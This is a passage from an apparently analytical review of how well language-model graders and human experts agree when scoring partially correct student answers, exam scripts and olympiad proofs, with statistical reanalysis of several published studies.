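The version of the intraclass correlation that matches these results can be written as

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{S}{S+D},$$

where $S$ is the variance between the responses' underlying scores and $D$ is the variance between the scores that different raters give to the same response. If every response in a group deserves nearly the same score, $S$ is close to zero and the correlation will be low even if the raters differ only slightly.

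This effect is called range restriction. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined it in grant review after another study found zero agreement among reviewers of top-quality proposals. Using data on the full range of submissions, they showed that estimates of agreement from a narrow band of quality are likely to be zero under many scenarios.

The same check is possible here because Tang and colleagues published every score from the first round. The scores for three responses reproduce the correlation of 0.28, and those for the other seven reproduce the correlation of 0.92.

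| Middling response | Instructors' scores | Instructors' average | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 4 | 12, 14, 11, 9 | 11.5 | 13 |
| Student 6 | 16, 13, 13, 12 | 13.5 | 11 |
| Student 10 | 16, 16, 14, 11 | 14.25 | 18 |

The three averages for the middling responses span 2.75 points, while those for the extreme responses span 13.25. The middling group has a spread $S$ of 1.67 and a disagreement $D$ of 4.31, while the extreme group has an $S$ of 34.5 and a $D$ of 2.85. Combining one group's spread with the other's disagreement shows whether spread or disagreement matters more.

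| | Disagreement as on extreme responses | Disagreement as on middling responses |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of the extreme group | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Spread of the middling group | 0.37 | 0.28 |

If the instructors had agreed about the middling responses as well as they did about the extreme ones, the correlation would still have been only 0.37. Most of the fall from 0.92 to 0.28 therefore comes from the narrow range. The instructors did disagree more about middling work, but the standard deviation of their scores for the same response rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points on an 18-point scale. (One instructor's total for an extreme response is 20, which the rubric doesn't allow. Replacing it with 18 lowers the 1.7 to 1.5.)

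Even this difference may be partly an artefact of grouping responses by their average score. A response can average 18 out of 18 only if all four instructors give it 18, whereas a response they disagree on will tend to have an average nearer the middle.

About two thirds of the disagreement on the three middling responses came from some instructors being consistently stricter than others. The fourth instructor gave the lowest score to all three and to the two weakest responses, but the highest or joint-highest score to four of the best five. This instructor seems to have used more of the scale than the others, a habit that better calibration might correct.

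### The checklist and the full-credit example

In the second round, the range of scores probably favoured the checklist. Two responses averaged 6 and 6.75, Student 17's averaged 14.5, and the rest averaged 16.25 or more. The instructors differed so much on each response that no selection from the five averaging 14.5 to 18.25 could produce a correlation of 0.89. Unless the middling group included a perfect score, it must have included at least one of the two weak responses, and so spanned at least 7.75 points.

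The wider range would have raised the correlation even if the checklist had made no difference. The instructors' scores for Student 17, the one clearly middling response, had a standard deviation of 2.4 points out of 20, about the same as the largest for the three middling responses in the first round. The checklist may well have helped, since agreement across all ten responses rose from 0.88 to 0.94, but the rise from 0.28 to 0.89 is much weaker evidence of that than it appears.

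The effect of the full-credit example is harder to dismiss, because GPT-4o's scores changed by many points. The ranges below again cover the four temperatures.

| Response | Instructors' average | GPT-4o, no example | GPT-4o, one full-credit example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 17 | 14.5 | 9.25 to 13 | 3 to 6 |
| Student 18 | 18 | 19.75 to 20 | 8.75 to 12.5 |
| Student 20 | 6.75 | 6.5 to 9.75 | 12.5 to 15.75 |

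Tang and colleagues suggest that the example biased the model towards complete correctness and made it less sensitive to partial credit. Two of these three responses lost points, so a general increase in generosity cannot explain the change. The scores also became erratic. At one temperature, Student 20's score had a standard deviation of 7 points across runs. The experiment used one example and one older model, so it shows that an example can badly disrupt a grader but not how often that happens. The researchers recommend that any examples cover a range of performance levels.

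### Why experts agree more in some studies than in others

Some experts grade partially correct work consistently. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues found that a second expert's grading was stable across levels of quality, and *RealMath-Eval* reports 82% exact agreement between human experts. By contrast, two reviewers who scored 171 calculus answers with the same rubric agreed exactly on only about 45% of them in *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

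The grading scale could explain part of this difference. The sample rubric in Yu and colleagues' paper allows half points, which makes exact agreement harder. Suppose two experts each misjudge an answer by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a point, then round to the nearest available score. Away from the ends of the scale, they will agree exactly on about 49% of answers with whole points but about 27% with half points, even though they are equally accurate in both cases.

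Training and the choice of questions may also have mattered. The calculus project's reviewers were trained graduate, undergraduate and high-school students, while the physics instructors had taught the course and written the rubrics. The 171 answers came from questions the researchers had chosen for being difficult and heavy on algebra.

Graders can disagree even when they share a rubric, and when their rubrics differ, their scores can be far apart even if nobody makes a mistake. Yu and colleagues describe a student who, while trying to find the maximum of a function, made algebraic errors in the derivative, found only one of the two critical points and never calculated the maximum value. A teaching assistant whose rubric had a few broad categories gave 2 points. The automated grader, whose rubric added up credit for each component, gave 5. The researchers consider both scores defensible.

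Agreement also depends on the type of work. In *Seeing the Big Picture*, Henkel, Roberts and colleagues (2025) found nearly 100% agreement between people checking arithmetic answers. When two expert teachers judged 150 children's mathematical drawings as correct or incorrect, they initially agreed on about 76%, with a kappa of 0.45. They disagreed on about 36 drawings, but the researchers considered only 10 to 20 reasonably ambiguous, so much of the initial disagreement was probably avoidable.

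Experts who check proofs also disagree largely because they overlook errors. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), experts labeled model-written proofs as correct or incorrect, and pairs of experts agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had checked. The project's coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most involved an error one expert had missed. Clearer instructions would not have prevented those disagreements. But yes-or-no labels don't show whether experts disagree about giving a flawed proof a 2 or a 5, so they provide little evidence about partial credit.

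### Producing the reference grades

The Open Proof Corpus is a good model for producing reference grades on a large scale. Thirteen experts with experience at or near International Mathematical Olympiad level labelled 5,062 proofs in four weeks. First, four of them graded about 300 proofs in a pilot, roughly 35% of them twice. The team used the disagreements and the experts' questions to clarify which omissions were acceptable in a correct proof.

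Over the whole project, two experts graded about 10% of the proofs. When they disagreed, the coordinator checked whether the cause was a misunderstanding, an unclear instruction or an overlooked error. Experts could decline to grade a proof or mark their verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate each expert's error rate, $p$, from the rate of agreement. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

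$$0.904=(1-p)^2+p^2,$$

which gives $p\approx5\%$. This assumes that the experts' errors are independent. If a subtle flaw tends to escape both of them, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and the true error rate will be higher than 5%. Near misses are especially likely to cause this problem.

A test of partial credit needs more double-grading than a set of correct-or-incorrect labels, ideally two independent grades for every piece. If the budget is too small, the tester should double-grade mainly the work with grades in the middle of the scale, plus a random sample of the 7s. Without that sample, no second expert will check a near miss that the first expert mistook for a perfect proof.

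The experts should not see the grader's score before giving their own. In the calculus project, reviewers who examined the automated grader's output before scoring answers themselves gave scores within one point of the grader's on over 90% of answers. Teaching assistants' scores were within one point of the grader's on 68% to 86% of answers, depending on the quiz. The assistants used a different rubric, which could explain some of the gap, but seeing the grader's scores may also have influenced the reviewers.

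Help from a model carries a similar risk. After the experts had judged several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them a list of possible issues written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. The experts reported that this made them faster and more accurate, and their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly. Even so, testers should not show experts a list written by the model being tested, because it could direct them towards the flaws that model detects and away from those it misses.

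When two experts disagree, a third should read their reasons without knowing who gave which grade. Testers sometimes also re-examine cases in which the automated grader disagrees with the reference grade, as Grayzel did with a blind re-grade of 40 disputed proofs. This can reveal mistakes in the reference grades, but using the corrections to recalculate exact agreement can only raise the grader's score, because mistakes that the grader and the expert share still count as agreement. A fair check also includes re-grading a sample of the cases on which they agreed.

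*VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a way to tell error from real ambiguity, though for a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators explain their labels and later judge whether the explanations are valid. If annotators reject their own earlier explanation, the label counts as an error. Experts who disagree on a grade could do the same with their reasons for deducting points. If each expert still stands by their reasoning after seeing the other's, the tester should record both grades as acceptable, along with a single adjudicated grade for calculations that need one.

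Recording only one grade for each answer can change which automated grader looks best. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) reports that the graders that perform best when raters must choose one rating can be among the worst when several ratings count as correct. People and automated graders resolve ambiguity differently when forced to choose, so a test that accepts only one rating can mark a grader wrong for choosing another acceptable one.

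### The human yardstick at each level

Because experts disagree by different amounts at different levels of quality, the tester should report the typical difference between two experts at each level next to the grader's error. Both should be in points, since range restriction weakens correlations within a single level. The table illustrates this with the first round of the physics study, giving the average distance between a score and the mean of three instructors. For the first row, each instructor in turn is compared with the mean of the other three.

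| Score compared with three instructors | Extreme responses (7) | Middling responses (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining instructor's | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| GPT-4o's | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |

GPT-4o was closer to the consensus than a typical instructor on the extreme responses, but further away on the middling ones. This is not visible in the correlations, because adding GPT-4o raised the correlation for the middling responses from 0.28 to 0.30. Three responses are too few for a firm conclusion, and much of GPT-4o's error came from giving Student 10 full marks.

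The grader and the experts must also be compared with the same labels. In the study of children's drawings, the teachers' kappa of 0.45 measures their agreement with each other. Models that received a human description of each picture reached a kappa of 0.43 to 0.47, but this measures their agreement with the final labels, which a third person had helped to settle. If the labels on which the teachers agreed stayed the same, and the third person sided with one teacher in every other case, the average teacher matched the final label on 88% of drawings, compared with 72% to 75% for the models. The 88% is somewhat inflated because the teachers' own verdicts helped determine the labels, but the models were probably further from human performance than the kappas suggest.

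The simplest fair method is to compare the grader with one expert at a time, just as the experts are compared with each other. Let $V_{EE}$ be the average squared difference between two experts' grades at a given level, and $V_{GE}$ the average squared difference between the grader and a single expert. If all their errors are independent and the experts share no bias, each expert accounts for half of $V_{EE}$, and the grader's own average squared error is

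$$V_G=V_{GE}-\tfrac12V_{EE}.$$

Suppose $V_{EE}$ is 1.0 and $V_{GE}$ is 1.5 on proofs with an adjudicated grade of 5. Each expert's average squared error is then 0.5, and the grader's is 1.0. If $V_{GE}$ were also 1.0, the grader would be as accurate as a single expert, and the tester would probably gain more from clarifying the marking scheme than from replacing the grader.

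## How graders perform on student answers and exams

Marked exams are good test material because students write many half-right answers and teachers have already graded them. Researchers began reporting uneven accuracy on such answers soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. That year Kortemeyer found that GPT-4 graded introductory physics answers more leniently than people did and agreed with them most on strong answers. Chang and Ginter (2024) reported that GPT-4 failed too few short answers by Finnish undergraduates and placed too few in the bottom half of the scale. Grévisse (2024) found that models grading medical students agreed with teachers more on completely right and completely wrong answers than on partially correct ones. These studies did not establish whether people also find partially correct answers harder to grade. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026) review them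 in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* and add that comparison with human graders.

### Ten decisions about every answer

The researchers collected 304 test responses in Hebrew from 152 high-school students, who each answered two biology questions. One was about how carbon monoxide from cigarette smoke makes exercise harder, and the other was about how anaemia does. A biology education expert marked each of ten criteria as present or absent in each response. The number present is the response's level. A grader's error is the number of criteria on which its decision differs from the expert's, so a grader that marks one absent criterion as present and one present criterion as absent gets the level right but has an error of 2.

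A second expert and a small Hebrew language model also graded all the responses. The researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) the Hebrew model on 669 graded answers from an earlier year. Three general models, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, received a separate prompt for each criterion, with a few graded examples. Each answered every prompt three times, and the researchers used the majority answer. The table shows average errors on the smoking question at six of the eleven levels. GPT-5.2 and Claude had ten examples per prompt.

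| Criteria present | Second expert | Fine-tuned model | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o, 10 examples | GPT-4o, 2 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.64 | 1.32 | 0.64 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.27 | 1.33 | 2.25 | 2.17 | 3.17 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.91 | 1.61 | 2.96 | 2.43 | 3.00 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

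On the smoking question, GPT-5.2 was off by an average of 0.09 criteria on complete answers and 2.96 on answers that met six criteria. On the anaemia question, it was off by 0 and 2.61. The second expert's average error never exceeded 0.67 at any level (the number of criteria met) on either question, although it was slightly higher at the middle levels on the smoking question. Each level has only about 14 responses on average, so individual averages are rough, but the GPT models' errors peak at the middle levels on both questions. At levels 4 to 7, the average error was above two criteria in 47 of the 48 combinations of question, level and GPT set-up.

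The limits of the scale, which can make a grader look more accurate at both ends, can't explain this peak. The grader makes ten separate decisions about every response, and all ten can be wrong at any level. Suppose it wrongly credits a missing criterion with probability $a$ and overlooks a present one with probability $b$. At level $k$ its expected error is

$$E_k=(10-k)\,a+k\,b.$$

The predicted error is a straight line from $10a$ at level 0 to $10b$ at level 10, so no level in between can have a larger predicted error than both ends. On the smoking question, GPT-5.2's errors at levels 0 and 10 give $a=0.11$ and $b=0.009$, which predict an error of 0.49 at level 6, but the actual error was six times as large.

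The individual decisions must therefore be harder in mixed answers. One likely reason is that a half-finished explanation hints at many criteria without clearly stating them, while an empty answer contains nothing resembling a criterion and a complete one states them all. For example, one criterion concerns changes in energy production, and the grader has to decide whether a student meets it by writing that smokers "get less oxygen, so their muscles are weak".

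The study does not report whether the models were too generous or too strict with middling answers. The direction of the errors is certain only at the ends of the scale, because every error at level 0 gives undeserved credit and every error at level 10 overlooks an idea.

### Claude on the second question

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of the three general models on the smoking question but by far the least accurate on the anaemia question. Its errors on the anaemia question were largest for the poorest answers: 5.57 criteria at level 0, 4.00 at level 5 and 2.18 at level 10. In answers where the expert found none of the ten ideas, Claude credited more than five.

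These errors lie close to the straight line in the formula above. The errors at the two ends give $a=0.56$ and $b=0.22$, which predict an error of 3.9 at level 5, almost exactly the observed error. So Claude behaved like a grader that credits over half of the missing criteria in any answer, good or bad. This is a general failure on this question, unlike the GPT models' trouble with mixed answers.

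The cause is unknown. The researchers took their prompts from earlier work with GPT-4o and note that prompts written for each model might give different results. The two questions share a rubric and expect the same structure of explanation, so a good result on one question is weak evidence of how the model will do on even a very similar one. The researchers' suggestion of sending people only the answers with middling scores also looks riskier, because the model would have given many worthless answers a middling or better score and might have given some a high one.

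### Examples and fine-tuning

GPT-4o became more accurate when given more graded examples, mostly on answers in the middle of the range. Its error at level 5 of the smoking question fell from 3.50 with two examples per prompt to 2.40 with ten. Most of the improvement came by the sixth example. For complete answers, two examples were already enough. The comparison is fairly clean because the model and instructions stayed the same.

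The fine-tuned model did better still, with an error of at most 1.50 at any level. Gurin Schleifer and colleagues conclude that the weakness at the middle levels depends strongly on how much a grader has been adapted to the task. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the GPT models doesn't isolate the effect of adaptation, however, because they are also different kinds of model. The fine-tuned model learned from the same expert whose grades are treated as correct in the test, so it may have picked up that expert's habits as well as the rubric. It was also worse than the GPT models on complete answers, with an error of 1.18 on the anaemia question, where every GPT set-up had an error of 0.

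### Physics exams: the right band but the wrong mark

Whether graders look weak on partially correct work also depends on how fine a grade the user wants. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 grade 10,364 scanned pages from a national olympiad exam in India, the camp that selects the country's olympiad team, and a university quantum mechanics exam. They gave the model the official solutions and detailed rubrics, and compared its marks with the final official marks on 7,058 question parts.

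After the first round of grading, they studied the disagreements, rewrote the rubrics for three questions, and told the model to work page by page and note where it found the evidence for each mark. In the second round, exact agreement over all parts rose from about 63% to 70%. On parts that had earned partial credit, it rose from 24.6% but reached only 32.8%.

Yet the model identified parts that deserved partial credit about as reliably as parts that deserved zero or full marks. In the second round, it gave a mark between zero and full to 86% of the parts with official partial credit, zero to 80% of those with an official zero, and full marks to 87% of those with official full marks.

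Neither comparison is quite fair. A three-mark question graded in half marks has five partial scores but only one zero and one full mark, so the partial band is easier to hit. Exact agreement instead favours the ends of the scale, because scores cannot go below zero or above full marks. Suppose a grader makes the same errors at every level and is exactly right on a share $q$ of partial-credit parts. Any error that is too low on a true zero becomes a zero and counts as correct, as does any error that is too high on a part that deserves full marks. The grader's exact agreement at the two ends therefore averages $(1+q)/2$, whether it is strict, lenient or neither.

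With $q$ at 33%, that average is 66%, while the actual average of 80% and 87% is about 84%. Roughly two thirds of the gap in exact agreement between partial-credit parts and the rest would therefore appear even if the grader were equally accurate everywhere. The remaining third suggests that partial credit really is harder for the model, but the estimate is rough because questions have different maximum marks.

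When the examiner and the model both gave partial credit, their marks differed by 0.72 on average in the second round. Errors of this size matter less when more marks are added together. The model's totals correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with the official totals, and 34 of the 40 quantum mechanics students would have received the same course grade. At the selection camp, where each candidate took five papers, the model and the examiners had the same top five students in a different order. Finer rankings were less reliable. In the national exam, the model's top ten included only three of the official top ten in the first round and seven in the second.

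Some wrong marks came from rubric lines that left too much to judgement. In a question on quantum search, one rubric required a correct diagram and a detailed description, but left graders to decide how to mark incomplete answers. The model gave 2 out of 3 for a plausible circuit sketch that lacked the required diagram, while the official mark was 0.5. With a new rubric that listed five specific items, the model also gave 0.5. Across all 40 students, exact agreement on this question rose from 15% to 45%.

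The second-round results probably overstate how well the model grades, because the researchers tested the new instructions on the same scripts they used to develop them. They recommend confirming the improvement on an exam that wasn't used in the revisions. No second examiner graded the scripts independently, so nobody knows how often two examiners would agree exactly on these partial-credit parts. The small study by Tang and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they always would.

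Some graders also misjudge partially correct work when they use coarse categories. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* tested 17 small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, that sorted science answers into five categories. On the hardest answers to grade, the models overused the "partially correct" label and also often labelled partially correct work as correct. These error patterns are more informative than the models' low accuracy on hard answers, which is guaranteed because the study defines a hard answer as one that many of the models graded wrongly.

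### Students' written mathematics

Recent models appear to do less well at grading mathematics exams. *RealMath-Eval* contains 224 solutions from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems. Four judges graded each solution using a reference answer that showed how many points a student had earned by each step. The table gives their results on these solutions and on a control set of 224 solutions that language models, acting as students, wrote for the same problems.

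| Judge | Exact score, real students | Off by 2 or more points, real students | Off by 2 or more points, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

An error of two points usually means that the judge wrongly credited or missed a substantial step. Even the best judge made such an error on more than a quarter of the real solutions. To see whether the marking scheme was ambiguous, the researchers had a second person grade 50 of the solutions without seeing the first grades. None of the 50 pairs of grades differed by two points or more. With so few solutions, the true rate for people could still be as high as 7%, but that is far below any judge's rate.

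All four judges did better on the control set of model-written solutions. A larger number of clear-cut solutions doesn't explain the difference, since 100 of the control solutions were of medium quality, compared with 97 of the real ones. Tidier writing doesn't seem to be the main reason either. When a model rewrote 72 real solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least two points, using textbook style and keeping the mathematics unchanged, Gemini 3 Pro still misjudged 64 of them by that much. The other eight are weak evidence that style matters, because a judge whose scores vary between runs would grade some of these solutions more accurately on a second run even if they were unchanged.

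These results are often relevant to partial credit, but they don't show that partially correct solutions are the hardest to grade. The researchers rated 59 of the real solutions as low quality, 97 as medium and 68 as high, but did not report the judges' errors for each group. Gemini 3 Pro's 64 large errors could all be on medium-quality solutions, or mostly on very weak ones.

The reasons for the errors are better documented. The researchers classified all 64 with the help of a language model and then corrected the labels by hand:

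- In 26 cases, the judge and the expert disagreed about how serious a mistake was, often because the judge gave credit for later steps that depended on it.
- In 20 cases, the judge was too lenient about a gap in the logic, such as a condition the student had not checked.
- In 18 cases, the student had skipped steps or left out definitions that the marking scheme required.

None of the 64 came from a judge failing to recognise an unusual but valid method.

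In one example from the first group, a student solving a 14-point trigonometry problem replaced $2\sin x\cos x$ with $2\sin 2x$, twice the correct value, and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. The expert gave 2 points. Gemini 3 Pro identified the mistake and labeled it major, but gave 11 points because the later steps followed correctly from it. In a geometry problem from the third group, the student wrote that three sides were equal "by the Law of Cosines" without showing the algebra. Gemini 3 Pro graded the answer as if the student had done the algebra and gave 14 out of 14, while the expert gave 9.

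Part of this leniency may come from the prompt, which told the judges to focus on mathematical understanding and to give credit for correct reasoning even if the presentation was poor. But the alternatives tested did not help much. Gemini 3 Pro's share of large errors rose from 28.7% to 34.8% when it was told to verify every step before scoring. Combining several runs by a vote gave 31.2%. Showing it one strong and one weak graded solution to the same problem gave 26.0%, but on a slightly different test set, which excluded those examples.

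### Strict graders and lenient graders

Gemini 3 Pro was too generous in all four cases that *RealMath-Eval* describes in detail, and GPT-5.5 also tended to give physics students too many marks. But OpenAI's o3-mini was stricter than the teaching assistants in the proof-based course that Mahinpei and colleagues studied. It lowered grades when students skipped steps that the course allowed them to skip, and sometimes when their approach differed from the instructor's solution.

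That study used 30 submissions for a proof question with five linked parts. Graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric item for solution quality in 87% of cases. The model agreed with the graduate assistants in 67% of cases and with the undergraduates in 63%. The gap was widest in the last part, where the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of submissions and the model agreed with each of them on only 33%. The later parts build on the earlier ones, so a grader has to decide how much to penalize an early mistake again. The physics rubrics had explicit rules for this, but GPT-5.5 sometimes applied them differently from the examiners.

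A grader's instructions can change how strict it is. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested six models on about 28 scripts from a seven-question discrete mathematics exam. The first prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, and the models graded too harshly. The second prompt included instructions to give credit for valid ideas even when the notation or wording was imperfect. The average error per question fell for all six models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it fell from 2.48 points to 1.88.

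A more lenient prompt moves scores closer to the human ones on average, but it does not necessarily make the grader better at telling strong work from weak. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average error in the total score fell from 12.7 points to 8.0, but the correlation between its totals and the human totals fell from 0.58 to 0.34. With only 28 scripts, the drop in correlation could be chance. Even with the lenient prompt, no model matched the human score exactly on more than 22% of answers, averaged over the questions. Sapkota and Murshed had only one set of human grades, so some of the remaining error may come from errors in those grades.

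Models also differ in strictness when they use the same instructions and pass mark. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (Zhao and Li, 2026), three models scored 996 science answers on five aspects, each from 0 to 4, and an answer passed if its average score was at least 3. GPT made 77 false passes and 77 false fails. Qianwen made 44 false passes but 125 false fails, so it failed half of the 250 correct answers.

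Both models scored correct answers higher on average than partially correct ones, but the scores were too close for any pass mark to separate the two groups cleanly. GPT gave correct answers an average of 3.18 and partially correct ones 2.53, with the pass mark between them. Qianwen's averages were 2.92 and 2.39, so even its average for correct answers fell just short of the pass mark. Lowering Qianwen's pass mark to 2.5 would pass 79% of the correct answers, but the share of passed answers that were correct would drop from 74% to 57%.

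### Essays without clear extremes

University essays show the opposite pattern to the biology answers. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models gave the weakest assignments too many marks and the strongest too few, so their errors were smallest near the middle. GPT-5.4 did this even though its prompt included a warning against bunching marks. Averaging the three models' marks did not solve the problem, because the models tended to err in the same direction.

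The difference probably has much to do with what counts as an extreme. A biology answer can contain all ten required ideas or none of them, and either case is easy to recognise. An essay has no such limits, and even the best and worst essays at these universities had a mixture of strengths and weaknesses that a grader had to weigh. The average mark was between 62 and 68 out of 100, and most marks were within about ten points of it.

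Noise in the human marks could also produce some of the effect. Earlier studies that Corsi and colleagues cite found correlations between two markers of 0.47 to 0.93 in compulsory parts of psychology degrees. Suppose the correlation is 0.7 and both markers spread their marks equally widely. When the first marker puts an essay ten points above the average, the second will put it only seven points above, on average. Judged against the first marker, the second would also seem to mark the best essays too low and the worst too high. Each assignment in the study had a single agreed mark, so the data can't show how far another human marker would have shared the models' apparent tendency to mark towards the middle.

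## How graders perform on mathematical proofs

Proofs are more like the biology answers than the essays, because complete proofs and proofs with no useful progress are both easy to describe. Most of the evidence on how graders handle proofs between these extremes comes from olympiad problems, and language models wrote nearly all of those proofs.

### Four classes for eight scores

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* groups the eight olympiad scores into four classes. A grader picks a class, and one score stands for all the scores in that class.

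| Class | Description | Experts' grades | Score for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Complete and rigorous | 7 | 7 |
| Almost | Nearly correct, with minor errors | 4 to 6 | 6 |
| Partial | Mostly incorrect, with some relevant results | 1 to 3 | 1 |
| Incorrect | Wrong or irrelevant | 0 | 0 |

IMO-GradingBench, from the same paper, contains 1,000 proofs that internal Google DeepMind models wrote for 30 olympiad-level problems. An expert graded each proof from 0 to 7. The harder problems have more Incorrect and Partial proofs, so some of a grader's errors on low-graded proofs may be due to the difficulty of the problems.

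The developers tested five models that saw only the problem and the proof. The models chose the right class, out of four, for between 44% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 54% (o3) of the proofs. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

### High correlations between averages

ProofAutoGrader appears to do much better. It prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reference solution and guidelines for the specific problem. Its developers used it to grade 14 AI systems' attempts at 30 basic and 30 advanced problems, then compared each system's average grade with the average from experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced. For 170 internal systems, it was 0.87 on the advanced problems.

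These correlations measure how well the grader ranks systems, which is much easier than grading a single proof. Suppose the experts' averages have a standard deviation of $s$ points across systems, and the grader's score for each proof is off by a random amount with standard deviation $e$. With $m$ proofs per system, the correlation between the two sets of averages will be about

$$r=\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2/m}}.$$

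On the advanced problems, $s$ is about 1.2 points and $m$ is 30. A grader with a random error of 2 points on every proof would be unreliable on any single proof, but its averages would still correlate with the experts' at 0.96. Much of the spread comes from Gemini Deep Think, which earned 66% of the available points. The next best system earned 38%, and half of the systems earned less than 12%. Without Gemini Deep Think, the same hypothetical grader's correlation with the experts would be only 0.90.

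Consistent errors may not lower the correlation. If a tenth of every system's proofs deserve a 6 and the grader gives all of them a 7, it fails to recognise any of these near misses, but every system's average score rises by the same 0.1 points.

The developers recommend that people check individual grades. They found that ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed high-level logical errors and sometimes marked down correct but unconventional solutions. In the 840 proofs from the 14 systems, it most often confused Incorrect with Partial, which are only one point apart on the four-score scale.

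### ProofAutoGrader on individual proofs

In *HYPERAGENTS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe a system that rewrites the code of AI agents, including its own, and test it on olympiad grading, among other tasks. They ran ProofAutoGrader's prompt on OpenAI's o4-mini, let the system modify this grader for 200 rounds, and called the result BetterGrader. The table compares the two graders' results on single proofs from IMO-GradingBench.

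| Experts' class | Proofs in class | ProofAutoGrader right | BetterGrader right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 300 | 275 (92%) | 257 (86%) |
| Almost | 162 | 13 (8%) | 43 (27%) |
| Partial | 238 | 47 (20%) | 72 (30%) |

The class sizes can be inferred from the reported results. BetterGrader recognised 30 more Almost proofs, which raised its recall (the share of a class that it labels correctly) by 18.52 percentage points, so there were 162 Almost proofs. The same calculation gives 238 Partial proofs. For Correct proofs, a recall of 91.67% and a drop of 6.00 points are consistent with a class of 300. ProofAutoGrader's overall accuracy of 56% implies that it also recognised roughly three quarters of the Incorrect proofs.

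ProofAutoGrader gave most proofs in the two middle classes the label at the nearest end of the scale. Of the 162 proofs in the Almost class, it labelled 98 Correct, 27 Incorrect and probably 24 Partial. Of the 238 in the Partial class, it labelled 137 Incorrect.

The grader promoted 60% of the Almost proofs to Correct but gave a lower label to only 8% of the Correct ones. It was harsh on weaker proofs, demoting 58% of the Partial ones to Incorrect while promoting only about a quarter of the Incorrect ones. Random noise would not produce this pattern. If the grader simply had trouble telling Almost from Correct, it would make the mistake about equally often in both directions.

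The prompt could explain some of the harshness. It reserves 6 points for proofs that have small errors but aren't missing a major component, so a proof that an expert would give a 4 fits none of the four options well. It also assigns 0 points to most progress that the guidelines don't list. But the prompt has no instruction to give a flawed proof 7 points. The grader more likely overlooked the flaw, or judged it too small to matter, in the 98 Almost proofs that it called Correct.

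The switch from Gemini 2.5 Pro to o4-mini is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor recall. In the earlier test without reference solutions, o4-mini chose the right class for 47% of the proofs, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The correlations can be high despite the low recall because grading an Almost proof as Correct, or a Partial proof as Incorrect, usually changes a system's average very little.

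BetterGrader uses the middle classes more. It labeled 70 Almost proofs Correct, down from 98, and 106 Partial proofs Incorrect, down from 137, but it also marked down 18 more of the Correct proofs. Overall accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the mean absolute error fell only slightly, from 17.8% to 17.5% of the scale.

Even the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The full benchmark includes 200 proofs that Zhang and colleagues used to give the system feedback or choose among its versions. On 100 proofs that they kept separate, BetterGrader graded 70 correctly and ProofAutoGrader 67. BetterGrader also labelled 43% of the Almost proofs Correct, so someone who accepts only proofs graded Correct would still accept many flawed ones.

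### Grading without a reference solution

The opposite error appears on low-scoring proofs when a grader has no reference solution. Mahdavi and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each proof step by step, list its errors and grade it from 0 to 7. They used two sets of proofs. The first contained 385 solutions that 12 models had written for the 2025 International and USA Mathematical Olympiads, with grades from the MathArena platform. So many of these had a grade of 0 that the researchers kept only about one in seven of the zeros. The second contained 90 solutions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts graded these from 1 to 4, and the researchers converted the grades to 1, 3, 5 and 7.

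The judge almost never gave a score below 3, and this upward shift is too large to be explained by the scale's lower limit. On the MathArena proofs, its scores were off by 2.32 points on average, whereas giving every proof the average grade would have produced an error of 1.87 points. The judge's average error would have been even larger if all the zeros had been included. It did rank good proofs above bad ones, however, so its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the experts' grades.

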